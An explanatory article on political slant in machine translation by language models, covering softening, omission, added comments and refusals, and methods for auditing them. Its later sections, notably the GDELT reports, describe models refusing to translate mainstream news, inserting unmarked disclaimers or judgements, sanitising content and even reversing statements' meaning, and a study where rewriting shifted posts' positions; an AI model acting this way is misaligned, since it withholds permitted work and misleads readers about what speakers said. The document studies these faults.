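# Political slant in translation by language models

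## What a translation of political speech should keep

Political slant in translation is a pattern of changes in meaning that favour one political side more often than the other. Scholars have argued since at least the 1980s over how much human translators alter what they translate. The question now applies to software too, because many people read foreign news, testimony and speeches translated by large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini that produce text by predicting the next word. Some of these readers did not choose to use one, because Google began using Gemini for text in Google Translate in December 2025, starting in the United States and India with English and nearly 20 other languages, including German (Yao 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*).

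Research on whether such translations lean politically is new. *We're Cooked!* (2026), a study of how models handle recipes that mention a conflict, lists earlier work that found political leanings and notes that most of it covers a single conflict, a few languages or closely related models.

### How a language model translates

A developer first trains the model on very large collections of text until it predicts the next word well. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and the developer's rules, such as those on violent or hateful content. To get a translation, a user supplies an instruction ("Translate into English") and the original text. The model calculates a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. It picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the output and repeats the calculation until the translation is complete. Each choice depends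 on the original text, the instruction, the words already written and what the model learned in both rounds of training.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied three families of models in 20 translation directions. They found that the models relied on one small set of attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier words, to write in the right language, and on another to preserve the meaning of the source. When the researchers amplified about 1 per cent of the heads for each task, a model translated roughly as well without an instruction as with one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, also traced translation mainly to a small share of heads, fewer than 5 per cent.

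Lasnier and colleagues found the parts of the models that seem to specialise in meaning by replacing the translations in their examples with random sentences in the same language. The difference between a translation and an unrelated sentence is much larger than the difference between "gunned down" and "used force against", so their result doesn't show that these parts preserve the slant of a political text.

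Earlier, dedicated translation systems also wrote word by word. The training and the input were different. A system such as Meta's NLLB learned from sentences paired with their translations, and it takes in only the text and codes for the source and target languages. It has no instruction to follow, and nobody has trained it to decline a request or attach a warning. (It can still pick up a slant from the translations it learned from.)

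Language models also tend to translate less literally than standard translation systems. Raunak, Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?*, found this for GPT translations out of English, above all with idioms, at similar or better quality scores. Human translators are less literal still. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, scored translations from English into 54 languages on an index from 0 (freest) to 1 (most literal). The human translations averaged 0.582, the larger of two Gemma 4 models from Google 0.594, and the translation system NLLB in normal use 0.61 to 0.62.

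How free a translation is, by itself, is a poor guide to its quality. When Marmonier and colleagues made NLLB choose its words by weighted chance, its translations were nearly as free as the human ones but had far more errors. When asked for up to five successive versions, each better than the last, the language models translated more and more freely, and the Gemma models ended well above the human level, at about 0.53. All these translations are from English, though, and an English speaker reading foreign news needs translations into English.

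### One sentence and what it carries

Take an invented example. A German politician says of a foreign government: "Die Regierung hat die Demonstranten niederschießen lassen." A good English version is "The government had the protesters gunned down." Faithfulness is the degree to which a translation says what the source text says, with the same force and the same attribution. Here a faithful translation has to keep six things:

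- The claim. Somebody shot protesters, and this is something that happened, as opposed to a threat or a fear.
- Who did what to whom. The government gave the order, people whom the speaker does not name fired, and the protesters were the victims. German packs the order into the little verb *lassen*. "The government gunned down the protesters" comes close, but it merges the one who ordered with the ones who shot.
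- The degree of certainty. *Hat* states a fact. "Die Regierung soll die Demonstranten haben niederschießen lassen", with the verb *soll*, would be hearsay: the government reportedly had them gunned down.
- The force. *Niederschießen* is a brutal verb. It does not settle whether anyone died, so "massacred" would go too far.
- The labels. *Demonstranten* are protesters or demonstrators, and the speaker could have called them something else.
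- The attribution, meaning whose claim it is. A German newspaper can mark a reported claim simply by changing *hat* to *habe*. English has no matching verb form, so the translator must put in something like "the politician said". A word-for-word version would turn somebody's accusation into the newspaper's own statement.

The last item shows why counting added words is a poor test. Sometimes a translator has to add words to stay faithful.

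Four other versions, also invented, each lose something:

| English version | What has changed |
|---|---|
| The government used force against the protesters. | Softening: the topic stays, the accusation weakens. "Force" could mean batons. |
| The protesters were shot. | Omission: the government has disappeared, and nothing marks the gap. |
| The government had the rioters gunned down. | Reframing: a new label shifts some of the blame to the victims. |
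| The government had the protesters gunned down, although this remains unconfirmed. | Addition: the doubt is not in the source text. |

The comment in the last version may well be true, but it is unfaithful because an English reader will take the doubt to be the politician's own. All four versions read well, and a single word choice can lead a model to the first. After "The government", both "had" and "used" are plausible next words, and if the model chooses "used", "force against the protesters" follows naturally.

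"The protesters were shot" may look the most harmless of the four, but it leaves out who shot them, and an experiment on American news suggests that this kind of omission can make readers blame the shooter less. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) showed 2,402 adults a story about a police killing in one of several wordings. Some read that a police officer killed a man, others that the man "was killed" or "died" in "an officer-involved shooting". When the sentence didn't say who killed him, the share who held the officer morally responsible fell by 9 percentage points, or 13 per cent, and support for legal penalties fell by 8 per cent. A passive sentence that still named the officer ("was killed by a police officer") made no significant difference.

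That evidence comes from English news stories, not translations, but it suggests where a translator should be strict. A translator can reorder the German sentence ("The protesters were gunned down on the government's orders") and lose little. Omitting the government loses more, and "The protesters were shot" omits it more completely than the wording in the experiment, which at least hinted at the police.

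### Error, changed meaning and slant

A translation that seems biased may simply be bad. Poor quality and changed meaning can occur separately, though they often occur together. "The government has made gun down the protesters" is ungrammatical but still conveys who ordered what, while "The government used force against the protesters" is fluent but means something different. Both problems can come from one misreading. The German verb *lassen* can mean "have something done" or "let", and a system that picks the wrong sense might produce "The government let the protesters shoot". Auditors sort such errors into formal categories.

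Translations are slanted when their changes of meaning favour one side more often than the other across many texts, so a single sentence cannot show slant.

Suppose a system translates 1,000 reports on a dispute between a government and its opposition, and changes the political meaning of 100. If chance decides whom each change helps, about 50 will help the government and about 50 the opposition. An exact tie is unlikely, but the gap will usually stay under 20, as it would between heads and tails in 100 tosses of a coin. Now suppose that 70 per cent of the changes help the government:

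| Reports translated | Reports with changed meaning | Gap between the sides if chance decides | Gap if 70 per cent help the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | usually under 20 (2% of reports) | about 40 (4%) |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | usually under 200 (0.2%) | about 4,000 (4%) |

As the number of reports grows, the random changes come closer to balancing out, while the slanted ones keep tilting the same share of the coverage. Small samples can mislead, because with only ten changes, a split of seven to three or worse happens by chance about a third of the time. Random changes also cancel only across the whole set of reports, so a witness whose one statement was mistranslated isn't helped by an opposite mistake in someone else's.

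Softening a statement in translation can help either its target or its speaker. Softening the German sentence helps the government it accuses, but softening a politician's insult may help the politician, who then sounds more reasonable abroad than at home. Even a rule that treats everyone alike can produce slant. If the opposition makes 80 of 100 harsh accusations and the government makes 20, a system that softens half of each side's accusations will weaken 40 of the opposition's and only 10 of the government's.

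Opposite leanings can also look like balance when both directions of translation are pooled. *We're Cooked!* cites work that found a left-wing lean in translations from Hebrew into English and a right-wing lean in the other direction, though not consistently across models. It also cites a study of a single civil-society document, which came out as more legitimate or less legitimate depending on whether the source text was in Russian or Ukrainian. The study shows that the meaning changed, but it would take a larger set of documents to tell whether that amounts to slant.

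### What human translators do

Human translators also fall short when their work is compared strictly with the source text. In *Translation and Conflict* (2006), the translation scholar Mona Baker describes how they frame political stories. They can set a story against another time or place, keep some material and omit the rest, choose the labels, or change how the people in the story relate to one another and to the reader.

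Labels are the clearest cases. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. Western writers call this the Suez Canal Crisis, and Arab writers call it the Tripartite Aggression. Neither name is hard to translate, as Baker (2018) points out in *Reenquadrando o conflito na tradução*, the Portuguese version of a 2007 article. But the names imply different stories about who was in the wrong, so a translator who swaps the author's label also replaces the author's story. A translator can instead keep the label and query it in a footnote, so that readers see the disagreement.

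Some of Baker's examples go much further. In *Jenin Jenin*, a 2002 documentary about an Israeli attack on a Palestinian camp, an old man says in Arabic that his home is no longer a home. The English subtitle has him say that not even Vietnam was this bad. If a model had produced that line, an auditor would record an omission and an addition. Baker thinks the mention of Vietnam had a purpose, which was to present the attack as a war when English-language media were calling it an "incursion".

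Accurately translated sentences can also support a political frame. Baker severely criticizes MEMRI, an institute that translates Arab and Iranian media for Western readers, but accepts that it takes care over accuracy. She objects to its choice of extreme texts and to the new headlines that MEMRI and an affiliated website put on them. Checking sentences against their originals would detect neither. Selection matters less when a user pastes in a text and asks for a translation, because the user chose the text.

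Baker picked these cases by hand, and she writes openly from one side of the Middle East conflict. They show that human translators frame what they translate and how they do it, but not how often. For softening, at least, there is more systematic research on interpreters at the European Parliament. Magdalena Bartłomiejczyk recounts in *Parliamentary impoliteness and the interpreter's gender* that she became interested in them after Nigel Farage told the President of the European Council that he had the "charisma of a damp rag". According to Science in Poland's *Lost in translation?*, she found that interpreters tend to smooth out controversial remarks, including racist and sexist ones.

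Baker and Chesterman (2008), in *Ethics of Renarration*, disagree about how much intervention by translators is acceptable. Baker holds that translation without intervention is "simply impossible", and that a person who repeated words without interpreting them would have to be a machine. Andrew Chesterman, also a translation scholar, grants that perfect neutrality is usually out of reach. But he objects that clients trust translators because professional norms require translators to aim for neutrality, and he asks what happens to that trust when clients learn of the distortions. Baker thinks the clients' expectation is based on an illusion, but she considers it unethical in principle to intervene without telling a client whom the translator respects, provided that nobody else's rights are at stake.

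A usable standard for software is a competent human translator who tries to be faithful and discloses any departures from the text. If good translators soften 15 of 100 harsh sentences and a model softens 20, the model's excess is five. If it softens ten, it is more faithful than they are in this respect. This comparison doesn't account for the combined effect of many translations. Human translators have different loyalties, so some of their framing may cancel out across thousands of them, but a single model can translate for millions of readers and will repeat any leaning it has in text after text.

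## Checking for softened tone

In the invented German example, translating *niederschießen* as "used force against" instead of "gunned down" made the accusation much weaker. Someone who knows both languages can catch such a change by ranking each strong word against its alternatives in the same language. In English, the alternatives include, from strongest to weakest, "massacred", "gunned down", "shot" and "used force against". *Niederschießen* is one of the stronger German options, so its translation should be one of the stronger English ones.

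Native readers are a better guide than a dictionary to whether a translation has softened the tone. Words that a dictionary treats as equivalent can differ in strength, and force also comes from swear words, sarcasm, punctuation and forms of address. Ideally, one group rates the source text and another rates the translation on the same scale, and neither sees the other text. A bilingual reader who sees both may read the tone of the original into a translation that has lost it.

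### What to measure

Suppose readers rate the harshness of four statements from 0 (mild) to 1 (brutal), and other readers rate two different translations of them. The numbers are invented:

| | Ratings of the four statements | Average | Spread | Correlation with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | |
| Translation pulled halfway to the middle | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1 |
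| Translation milder throughout | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1 |

The spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, reaching 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step. Both translations weaken the accusation rated 0.9, yet both correlate perfectly with the source. Pulling every rating towards the middle changes only the spread, while making the whole text milder changes only the average. A study that reports only one of these figures can therefore miss much of the softening.

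### The pull towards neutral

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, using programs in place of most of the human readers. They started with texts that native speakers had rated for politeness (exchanges between Wikipedia editors), intimacy (social media posts) or formality (Yahoo Answers). For example, "This has already been debated to death" was rated 0.024 out of 1 for politeness, while "Oh I believe this was already debated!" was rated 0.465.

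Speakers of different languages signal rudeness differently, so the researchers trained a separate scorer for each language and quality, 14 in all. Each scorer is a copy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, with further training to predict the native speakers' ratings. They then had six systems translate the texts and calculated how well style survived:

*A*(L₁, L₂) = *r*( C₁(X), C₂(T(X)) )

X is a set of texts in language L₁, and T(X) is its translation into L₂. C₁ and C₂ are the scorers for the two languages, and *r* is the correlation between their scores. *A* is close to 1 if the translations keep the same order as the originals from rudest to politest.

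Google Translate did best, with an average correlation of 0.58 across languages and qualities. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Llama model with 11 billion parameters came close, while NLLB and the small Gemma-7B did clearly worse. Google Translate and GPT-4 had the most trouble translating into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. These figures probably understate the systems' performance somewhat. The politeness scorers were typically off by about 0.16 on a scale where native comments have a spread of only about 0.2, and such noise lowers the correlation even for a perfect translation.

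The spread of politeness scores is more informative than the correlation, because correlation can't reveal an even pull towards the middle. Scores for comments by native speakers had a standard deviation of 0.23 in Spanish, 0.20 in Japanese and 0.20 in Chinese, compared with 0.17, 0.09 and 0.13 for English comments translated into those languages. Native speakers' comments included very rude and very polite ones, but few translations were at either extreme.

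Part of the narrower spread could arise without the translator softening anything. The translations come from English comments, not from the native comments they are compared with, so if English-speaking editors are less extreme, a faithful translation would have a narrower spread too. The scorers may also contribute, since a program trained to keep its errors small tends to give middling scores when its predictions are uncertain, and translated text differs from the text these scorers were trained on. But neither explanation seems to cover the whole gap, because when Havaldar and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the same English comments with a better method, the spread grew from 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.18, 0.13 and 0.15.

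The pull toward the middle of the politeness scale makes insults milder, but it also makes courtesies cooler, which isn't softening. Politeness is also only a proxy for political force. A diplomat can accuse a government of murder in courteous language, and a politeness scorer would register the courtesy but not the accusation.

### Instructions help, and quality scores don't notice

Developers often check translations with automatic quality scores, but Havaldar and colleagues found that two popular ones, GEMBA and CometKiwi, failed to track style. GEMBA prompts a language model to rate the translation, while CometKiwi is a program trained to estimate quality, and neither needs a reference translation. The two scores agreed well with each other, but their correlations with style alignment (the measure *A*) were either negative or too weak to distinguish from chance.

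The same scores, CometKiwi and GEMBA, barely changed when style improved. With a plain request to translate, GPT-4 averaged 0.53 for style alignment on politeness. A longer prompt, with an instruction to match the politeness of the original and a warning that word-for-word translation might not do so, raised this to 0.60. The researchers' own method, RASTA, raised it to 0.70. Meanwhile, CometKiwi went from 0.78 to 0.77, and GEMBA stayed at about 95 out of 100.

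RASTA shows the model how native speakers express the same degree of politeness. A program represents each text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers. The researchers average these numbers for, say, rude Japanese comments by native speakers, and again for Japanese translations of rude English comments. The gap between the two averages indicates how translations differ from native rudeness. To translate a new English comment, they shift its numbers by that gap and find the five native Japanese comments closest to the result. They give the model these five comments as examples, along with the politeness score it should aim for.

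Bilingual readers preferred RASTA to the prompt that asked for the same style in 61 per cent of comparisons for politeness and 63 per cent for formality, though they agreed with one another only weakly. RASTA can also add or change information, which is a drawback for political texts. The readers' instructions said that some translations would contain new or modified information to reflect politeness better. One RASTA translation from Japanese inserts "it's important to note", which has no equivalent in the original and would count as an addition in testimony or a quotation.

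The simple instruction is safer, but it doesn't work for every model. With the Llama model, it barely changed the results for politeness (0.52 to 0.53) and worsened those for intimacy (0.48 to 0.45) and formality (0.44 to 0.38).

### Newer models

GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 are several generations old, and newer tests give a better picture, though none repeats the same measurements. In *Be My Cheese?* (2026), Van Doren, Ford and colleagues had 75 native speakers of 15 languages rate translations of English marketing emails. On a scale from 0 to 3 for faithfulness to the original's style, GPT-5 averaged 2.23 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2.08. All seven models together averaged 1.90 for style, slightly above their 1.79 for faithfulness to content. But marketing emails contain puns and holiday greetings and hardly any accusations, and the scores don't show whether a translation was too mild or too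 strong.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety filter for many languages, reports that leading models still turn slang and terse internet requests into clean, formal prose unless told otherwise. The developers made the model write down the source text's register, tone and voice on a separate line before translating, and forbade it to "improve" anything. Their observation comes from practice rather than a count, but the method is easy to copy, and the extra line lets a user check whether the model has at least recognised an angry text as angry.

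The most relevant recent test, Skórski's *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), is more encouraging. Skórski used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Many were political and came from discussions of American and French politics, a US election, #MeToo, Black Lives Matter and the 2015 unrest in Baltimore. Skórski prompted the model to "preserve tone exactly", including slang, vulgarity, sarcasm, humour and aggression.

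A Claude model then audited about 200 posts from each of ten groups:

| Result of the audit | Share of posts | What the class includes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6% | No fault found |
| Minor fault | 3.9% | Softened tone, inconsistent slang, formatting faults |
| Error | 1.5% | Bad grammar, reversed meaning, untranslated passages, needless refusals |

Softening is only one of the minor faults, so by this count it was the main problem in fewer than 4 posts in 100, a low rate for posts full of abuse and sarcasm. The rate is probably also near the best this model can do, because few people who paste in a foreign article ask for the exact tone.

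The auditor is the larger worry, because if a Claude model treats a mild Polish phrase as equal in strength to the English one when translating, another Claude model may make the same mistake when judging. Skórski had also used a language model as a judge to refine the prompt, which favours translations that such a judge will score highly. He notes that a human validated the scores, and tone was one of the judge's four criteria, so it was better suited to checking tone than a general quality score. Even so, a small shift in tone, such as one that narrows the spread of politeness, could easily pass as "clean" when there are only three classes.

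His other checks are weaker evidence about whether translation preserves force. The English and Polish posts scored as very similar in meaning on a numerical measure, and programs that detect moral themes such as care or fairness worked almost as well on the Polish versions. But a program could recognise harm in both "gunned down the protesters" and "used force against the protesters". These checks support his conclusion that researchers can study moral themes in translation, but that doesn't require translations to keep the force of each accusation.

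Some errors made the tone harsher rather than softer. Where an English user asked whether he was wrong for "sleeping with her", the Polish version used a much coarser verb. The prompt may have encouraged this. Its rules said to leave "smh" ("shaking my head") unchanged, but its sample translation of a tweet about men in power replaced this mild expression with a Polish obscenity. An instruction against softening can make a translation harsher than the original, and an auditor who checks only for softening will miss this.

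Comparing the ten groups also gives a rough check of whether faults favour one side. Minor faults appeared in 7 per cent of posts on All Lives Matter, a slogan many people used in response to Black Lives Matter, and in 3.5 per cent of posts on Black Lives Matter itself. That is about 14 posts against 7, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups can include supporters and critics, and nobody sorted the faults by which side they helped, so the figures are not evidence of slant. Skórski attributes the lower scores in some groups to dialect.

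These findings cover only social media posts translated in one direction. News may differ, since GDELT, which monitors news media worldwide, has reported changes of tone in machine-translated articles. The direction of translation can also matter, as the opposite leanings between Hebrew and English suggest.

### Sentiment and emotion

Researchers who study sentiment count emotional words, which is cruder than rating whole sentences but easier on a large scale. Their results don't show a simple pattern of softening.

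*Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) examines press conferences that Russian presidents gave at G8 and G20 summits between 2000 and 2015. It compares the Russian transcripts with the Kremlin's official English translations and with Google Translate's output, using lists of positive words, negative words and words that express certainty or doubt. The Russian texts contained fewer emotional words than is usual in Russian, but both English versions contained about as many as is normal in English. The translations thus made restrained language more ordinary and, if anything, more emotional.

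Google Translate also exaggerated the changes in tone from one presidential term to the next more than the human translators did. It used a narrower vocabulary for certainty and doubt, repeating a few common words where human translators chose among several. The same narrowing appeared in three classic Russian novels, where the difference was statistically significant. For political texts this may matter as much as lost emotion, because the choice between "suspects", "believes" and "is convinced" can be the whole content of a statement. But the political sample is small, and counting words from a list ignores context, so "not a disaster" would count as negative.

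A study of fiction found lost peaks. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, took 121 passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* and compared Italian versions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model with a published human translation. They picked the 20 sentences in which the human translator had used the most intensely emotional words, and counted a peak as preserved if the model's version came reasonably close in intensity. Each model preserved only five or six of the 20. (The percentages printed beside these counts, 38 to 46, don't match them, but either way it is fewer than half.)

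Professional translators who corrected the output raised the number to eight for GPT-3.5 and seven for GPT-4. For Mistral, the weakest of the three, it fell from six to four. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that correcting Mistral's obvious errors left the translators less attention for emotion. Human editing may therefore fail to restore the tone of a poor translation. However, the study compared the output with a single human translation, not with Atwood's English, so some of the "lost" peaks may be places where the Italian translator made the text more emotional than the original.

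The same researchers then ran a larger test on a million words and word fragments of Italian science fiction by amateur writers. They translated it into English with NLLB and with TowerPlus, a small language model specialised in translation. Both translations contained more emotional vocabulary than the source. Their results were similar on calm passages but differed on highly emotional ones.

These findings make more sense together if models favour typical phrasing rather than mild phrasing. A model usually picks likely words, and exceptionally brutal, cold or courteous phrases are less common than average ones. That would explain why extremes of politeness disappear, why a novel loses its emotional peaks, and why dry questions at a summit become livelier. This is a hypothesis, and human translators show some of the same tendency. In political texts, favouring typical phrasing would soften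 the harshest speakers most, and therefore whichever side makes more of the harsh accusations.

### Why a toxicity test can miss softening

Some developers test whether their systems add toxicity, meaning insults, hate or obscenity that the source text doesn't contain. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Meta's translation systems for up to 1,600 languages. A program scored the toxicity of each source sentence and its translation, with a correction for its tendency to score some languages higher than others. The researchers flagged a translation if its score exceeded the source's by more than a set threshold and it had more than a 20 per cent probability of being toxic. Across 207 languages, they flagged fewer than 1.5 per cent of translations for every system, including two older ones.

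Alastruey and colleagues conclude that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source, but their test supports only the claim that the systems seldom add any. It flags increases in toxicity and never decreases, so a system that softened every insult would get a perfect score. The test sentences were also deliberately harmless, which left almost nothing to soften. The researchers suggest that different sentences might be better at triggering added toxicity.

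Such a test can reveal softening if it starts from texts that contain insults and threats and counts both the passages that become milder and those that become harsher. The two counts have to stay separate because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a system weakens 100 insults and sharpens 100 others by the same amount, the average change is zero, although 200 speakers have been misrepresented. A good result would be few changes in either direction.

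*Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) treats lost toxicity as a fault and shows that it can be reduced. Suitable sample translations helped the model keep more of the toxic language when it translated Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) points out that models with safety training sometimes decline to translate toxic texts, so tests built from such texts are likely to have gaps in their results.

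### When a model rewrites instead of translating

The clearest evidence that language models can shift political positions comes from a study of rewriting rather than translation. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues at Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany gave nine models English posts on disputed topics. They asked the models to "improve" each post, make it "more engaging" or write a "more polished" version, with a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. Programs then scored the original and the new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

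Most of the shifts made a post somewhat more or less favourable without changing sides. But some posts did change sides, and often mainly in one direction. These are the rates for gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the study:

| Topic of the post | From against to in favour | From in favour to against |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 18.8% | 0.92% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 14.87% | 0.64% |
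| Abortion | 5.64% | 0.89% |
| Donald Trump | 3.62% | 2.73% |

On feminism, changes in one direction are about 20 times as frequent as changes in the other, which indicates slant. On Donald Trump, the two directions nearly balance. Some smaller models made far more changes, and one Gemma model moved 61 per cent of the posts against feminism to the other side. The university's own summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), reports that different models tended to push in similar directions, for example towards gun control and away from the death penalty.

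The scoring programs classified only about 82 per cent of human posts on feminism correctly, so some of the apparent changes of side are probably scoring errors. Errors alone are unlikely to explain the pattern, though, because the scores shifted in the expected directions when Tsirtsis and colleagues told the models to adopt various ideological viewpoints.

Translation would not necessarily make 19 per cent of anti-feminist posts change sides. A model asked to make a post more engaging can choose new arguments, hashtags and a new tone, whereas a translator has to find a counterpart for each phrase and so has much less freedom. In one case, a model improving a sarcastic post about cracking ice replaced the closing tag "#climatechangehoax" with "#ClimateAction". A translator could have copied the original tag. The posts were also very short, so a model that missed the sarcasm had little else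 to show it the writer's view, whereas a news article or speech usually makes the position clear repeatedly.

The rates could underestimate slant in translation because they count only changes of side. A translation can keep a speaker firmly against the government while softening "murderers" to "officials responsible for deaths". A system could do this often and still score close to zero on a test of positions.

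The experiment does show that models can shift a post's position even when told to keep its meaning, and that asking a model for its opinions is a poor substitute for testing its output. The models' opinions correlated only moderately with the shifts in their edits (0.41), and they spoke favourably of atheism but tended to edit posts against it. Translation and editing also overlap in practice. Someone who asks for "a polished English version" of a foreign speech is asking for both, which may make a shifted position more likely than a plain request to translate would.

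## Checking for missing, refused and added text

Readers are less likely to notice a missing sentence than a softened one, because an omission leaves no sign if the text around it reads well. Someone therefore has to compare the translation with its source, sentence by sentence, and look for source sentences without a counterpart, merged sentences, refusals, and added text.

In this invented news item, English stands in for the German source text:

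| Source text | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The government had the protesters gunned down. | The government had the protesters gunned down, | Match |
| The minister denies it. | which the minister denies. | Merged, nothing lost |
| Two of the dead were children. | | Omission |
| | These claims remain unverified. | Addition |
| The opposition demands an inquiry. | The opposition demands an inquiry. | Match |

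The source has four sentences and the translation has three. The harmless merger alone would account for that difference, so counting sentences would not reveal that the translation omits the children and adds doubt.

Comparing lengths doesn't work well either. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four leading models translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Grok 4.3 left out far more than the others, yet its translations were on average 6 per cent longer than the human ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were 6 per cent shorter but had hardly any serious omissions.

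### Matching long texts by program

A program can do a first round of matching. It represents each word in its context by a list of numbers, as RASTA does for whole texts, and compares the numbers across the two languages. It then gives each source word a score for how likely it is to be missing:

*d*ᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ

*S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between word *i* of the source and word *j* of the translation, with a maximum of 1. A source word's score is near 0 if the word has a close counterpart in the translation, and a high score suggests that it has none. The same calculation from the translation to the source finds additions.

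In a long document, a word may be matched to one in the wrong place. If an article mentions the government ten times and the translation drops one of those sentences, "government" in the dropped sentence still has nine good matches elsewhere. To prevent this, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, use a program that divides both texts into halves, keeps the pairs of sections that resemble each other, and divides those again until it reaches single words. A word can then match only words in roughly the corresponding part of the translation.

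They tested the method on translations in which professionals had marked omissions and additions. In English–German documents, a missing word scored higher than a preserved one in about 87 per cent of random pairs, compared with 83 per cent without the narrowing. For Japanese–Chinese, the figure rose from 73 to 79 per cent. The method is accurate enough to help a reviewer decide where to look first, but not to count omissions automatically. Most words in a typical translation are preserved, so even at a low error rate, false alarms would far outnumber the real omissions.

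Asking a chatbot to match two long documents in a single request is a poor way to compare them. GPT-5.4-mini matched words within single sentences fairly well for some language pairs. When Wastl and colleagues gave it whole documents, its error rate was at least 0.93 for all six pairs, where 1 means it got nothing right. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) tested matching classical texts with their translations. It found that a single request recovered 71.5 per cent of the matches across whole documents, and only 49 per cent in one of them. An agent, a model that can split the work and check it over many steps, did better. Someone working by hand can also split the texts into short sections before comparing them.

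### Small additions

Additions range from whole paragraphs to a single word. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe cases from their work at Language Weaver, which makes translation software. One English sentence called the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" a grave threat to peace. The Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea. That may be a sensible guess, but if the speaker meant Iran, the translation attributes the threat to the wrong country.

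Their checker flags any two or more consecutive words in the translation that have no counterpart in the source. It caught all 54 outputs in a set with large faults, mostly refusals and the model's own explanations. Small additions were much harder to find. Among 197 translations from English into Italian, the checker found 17 of the 22 that contained one, but it also flagged 59 where annotators had marked no addition. The five additions it missed were too short, and flagging single words produced too many false alarms. In political texts, a single word such as "alleged" may be the most important addition.

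Some words flagged as additions are part of a good translation. Vasileva and Sim give the example of "Biden's DOJ", which an Italian version spelled out as Biden's Department of Justice. A person therefore has to decide whether the extra words add a claim or only express what the source already implies.

### How a refusal disappears

Someone using a chatbot will notice a reply such as "I apologize, but I don't feel comfortable translating that" and can try another system. Newsrooms, researchers and companies may instead use an automated pipeline, which sends thousands of texts to a model and stores whatever comes back. A refusal can go unnoticed there in several ways.

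When a model refuses to translate a text, the software may store the refusal as if it were the translation. Vasileva and Sim found such refusals among translation outputs. The stated reasons were vulgar language, threats and copyright, though in one case the source was only an angry complaint about a file that wouldn't open. Searching for common English refusal phrases catches some refusals, but *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that such a search missed one written in Swahili.

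The software may also skip a sentence after an error message, leaving a gap that nobody sees, or record an incomplete answer as a success. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a connection that ends after two paragraphs and half a sentence, and answers that omit most of a multi-paragraph text. A simple safeguard is to number every source sentence, require an output for each number and print a warning wherever one is missing.

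*HaloGuard 1.0* adds two checks. One discards a translation of eight or more words if fewer than 40 per cent of its words are distinct, or if any pair of neighbouring words occurs four or more times. This catches a model stuck in a loop, but it was designed for short requests and would also discard a speech with a refrain. The other uses a second model to find translations that soften, sanitise or summarise the original. The developers turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba because leading models couldn't judge such translations reliably.

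*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) provides labels that a reviewer can use for any text:

| Label | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Refused | Declined the task because of the content |
| Disclaimer | Added a warning or note about the content |
| Moralizing | Added a judgement on the acts or people described |
| Sanitized | Did the task but omitted or softened explicit details |

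In translation tasks, agreement between the judges was 0.98 for refusals and 0.80 for disclaimers, where 1 is perfect. The study concentrated on these two categories and set aside the others, including "sanitized", which is the hardest to spot for someone who reads only the translation.

### GDELT's reports from translated news

The GDELT Project encountered all these problems when it used language models to translate news from around the world. Its *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* reports that models routinely declined to translate mainstream articles because the story supposedly conflicted with the developer's values. They also changed the tone. For example, replacing "Bidenomics" with "President Biden's economic policies" can make an attack on Biden read as neutral. The models also inserted their own comments, usually without marking them.

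The most serious examples involve Kremlin statements. According to the GDELT Project, models could rewrite these so thoroughly that they praised the Ukrainian government and condemned Putin. As an example of an unmarked comment, the post says that a model translating a statement that Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis "might" add that this is a false claim meant to justify an unprovoked invasion. An analyst reading the translation would think that the Russian government had admitted to lying. The word "might" suggests that this example is an illustration and not a recorded output.

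A second post a day later, the GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, lists topics that models refused at "vastly higher rates" than others, including Islam and other non-Western religions, indigenous peoples, women's and LGBTQ+ issues, and discrimination. If this is accurate, refusals meant to protect vulnerable groups mostly removed news about those groups.

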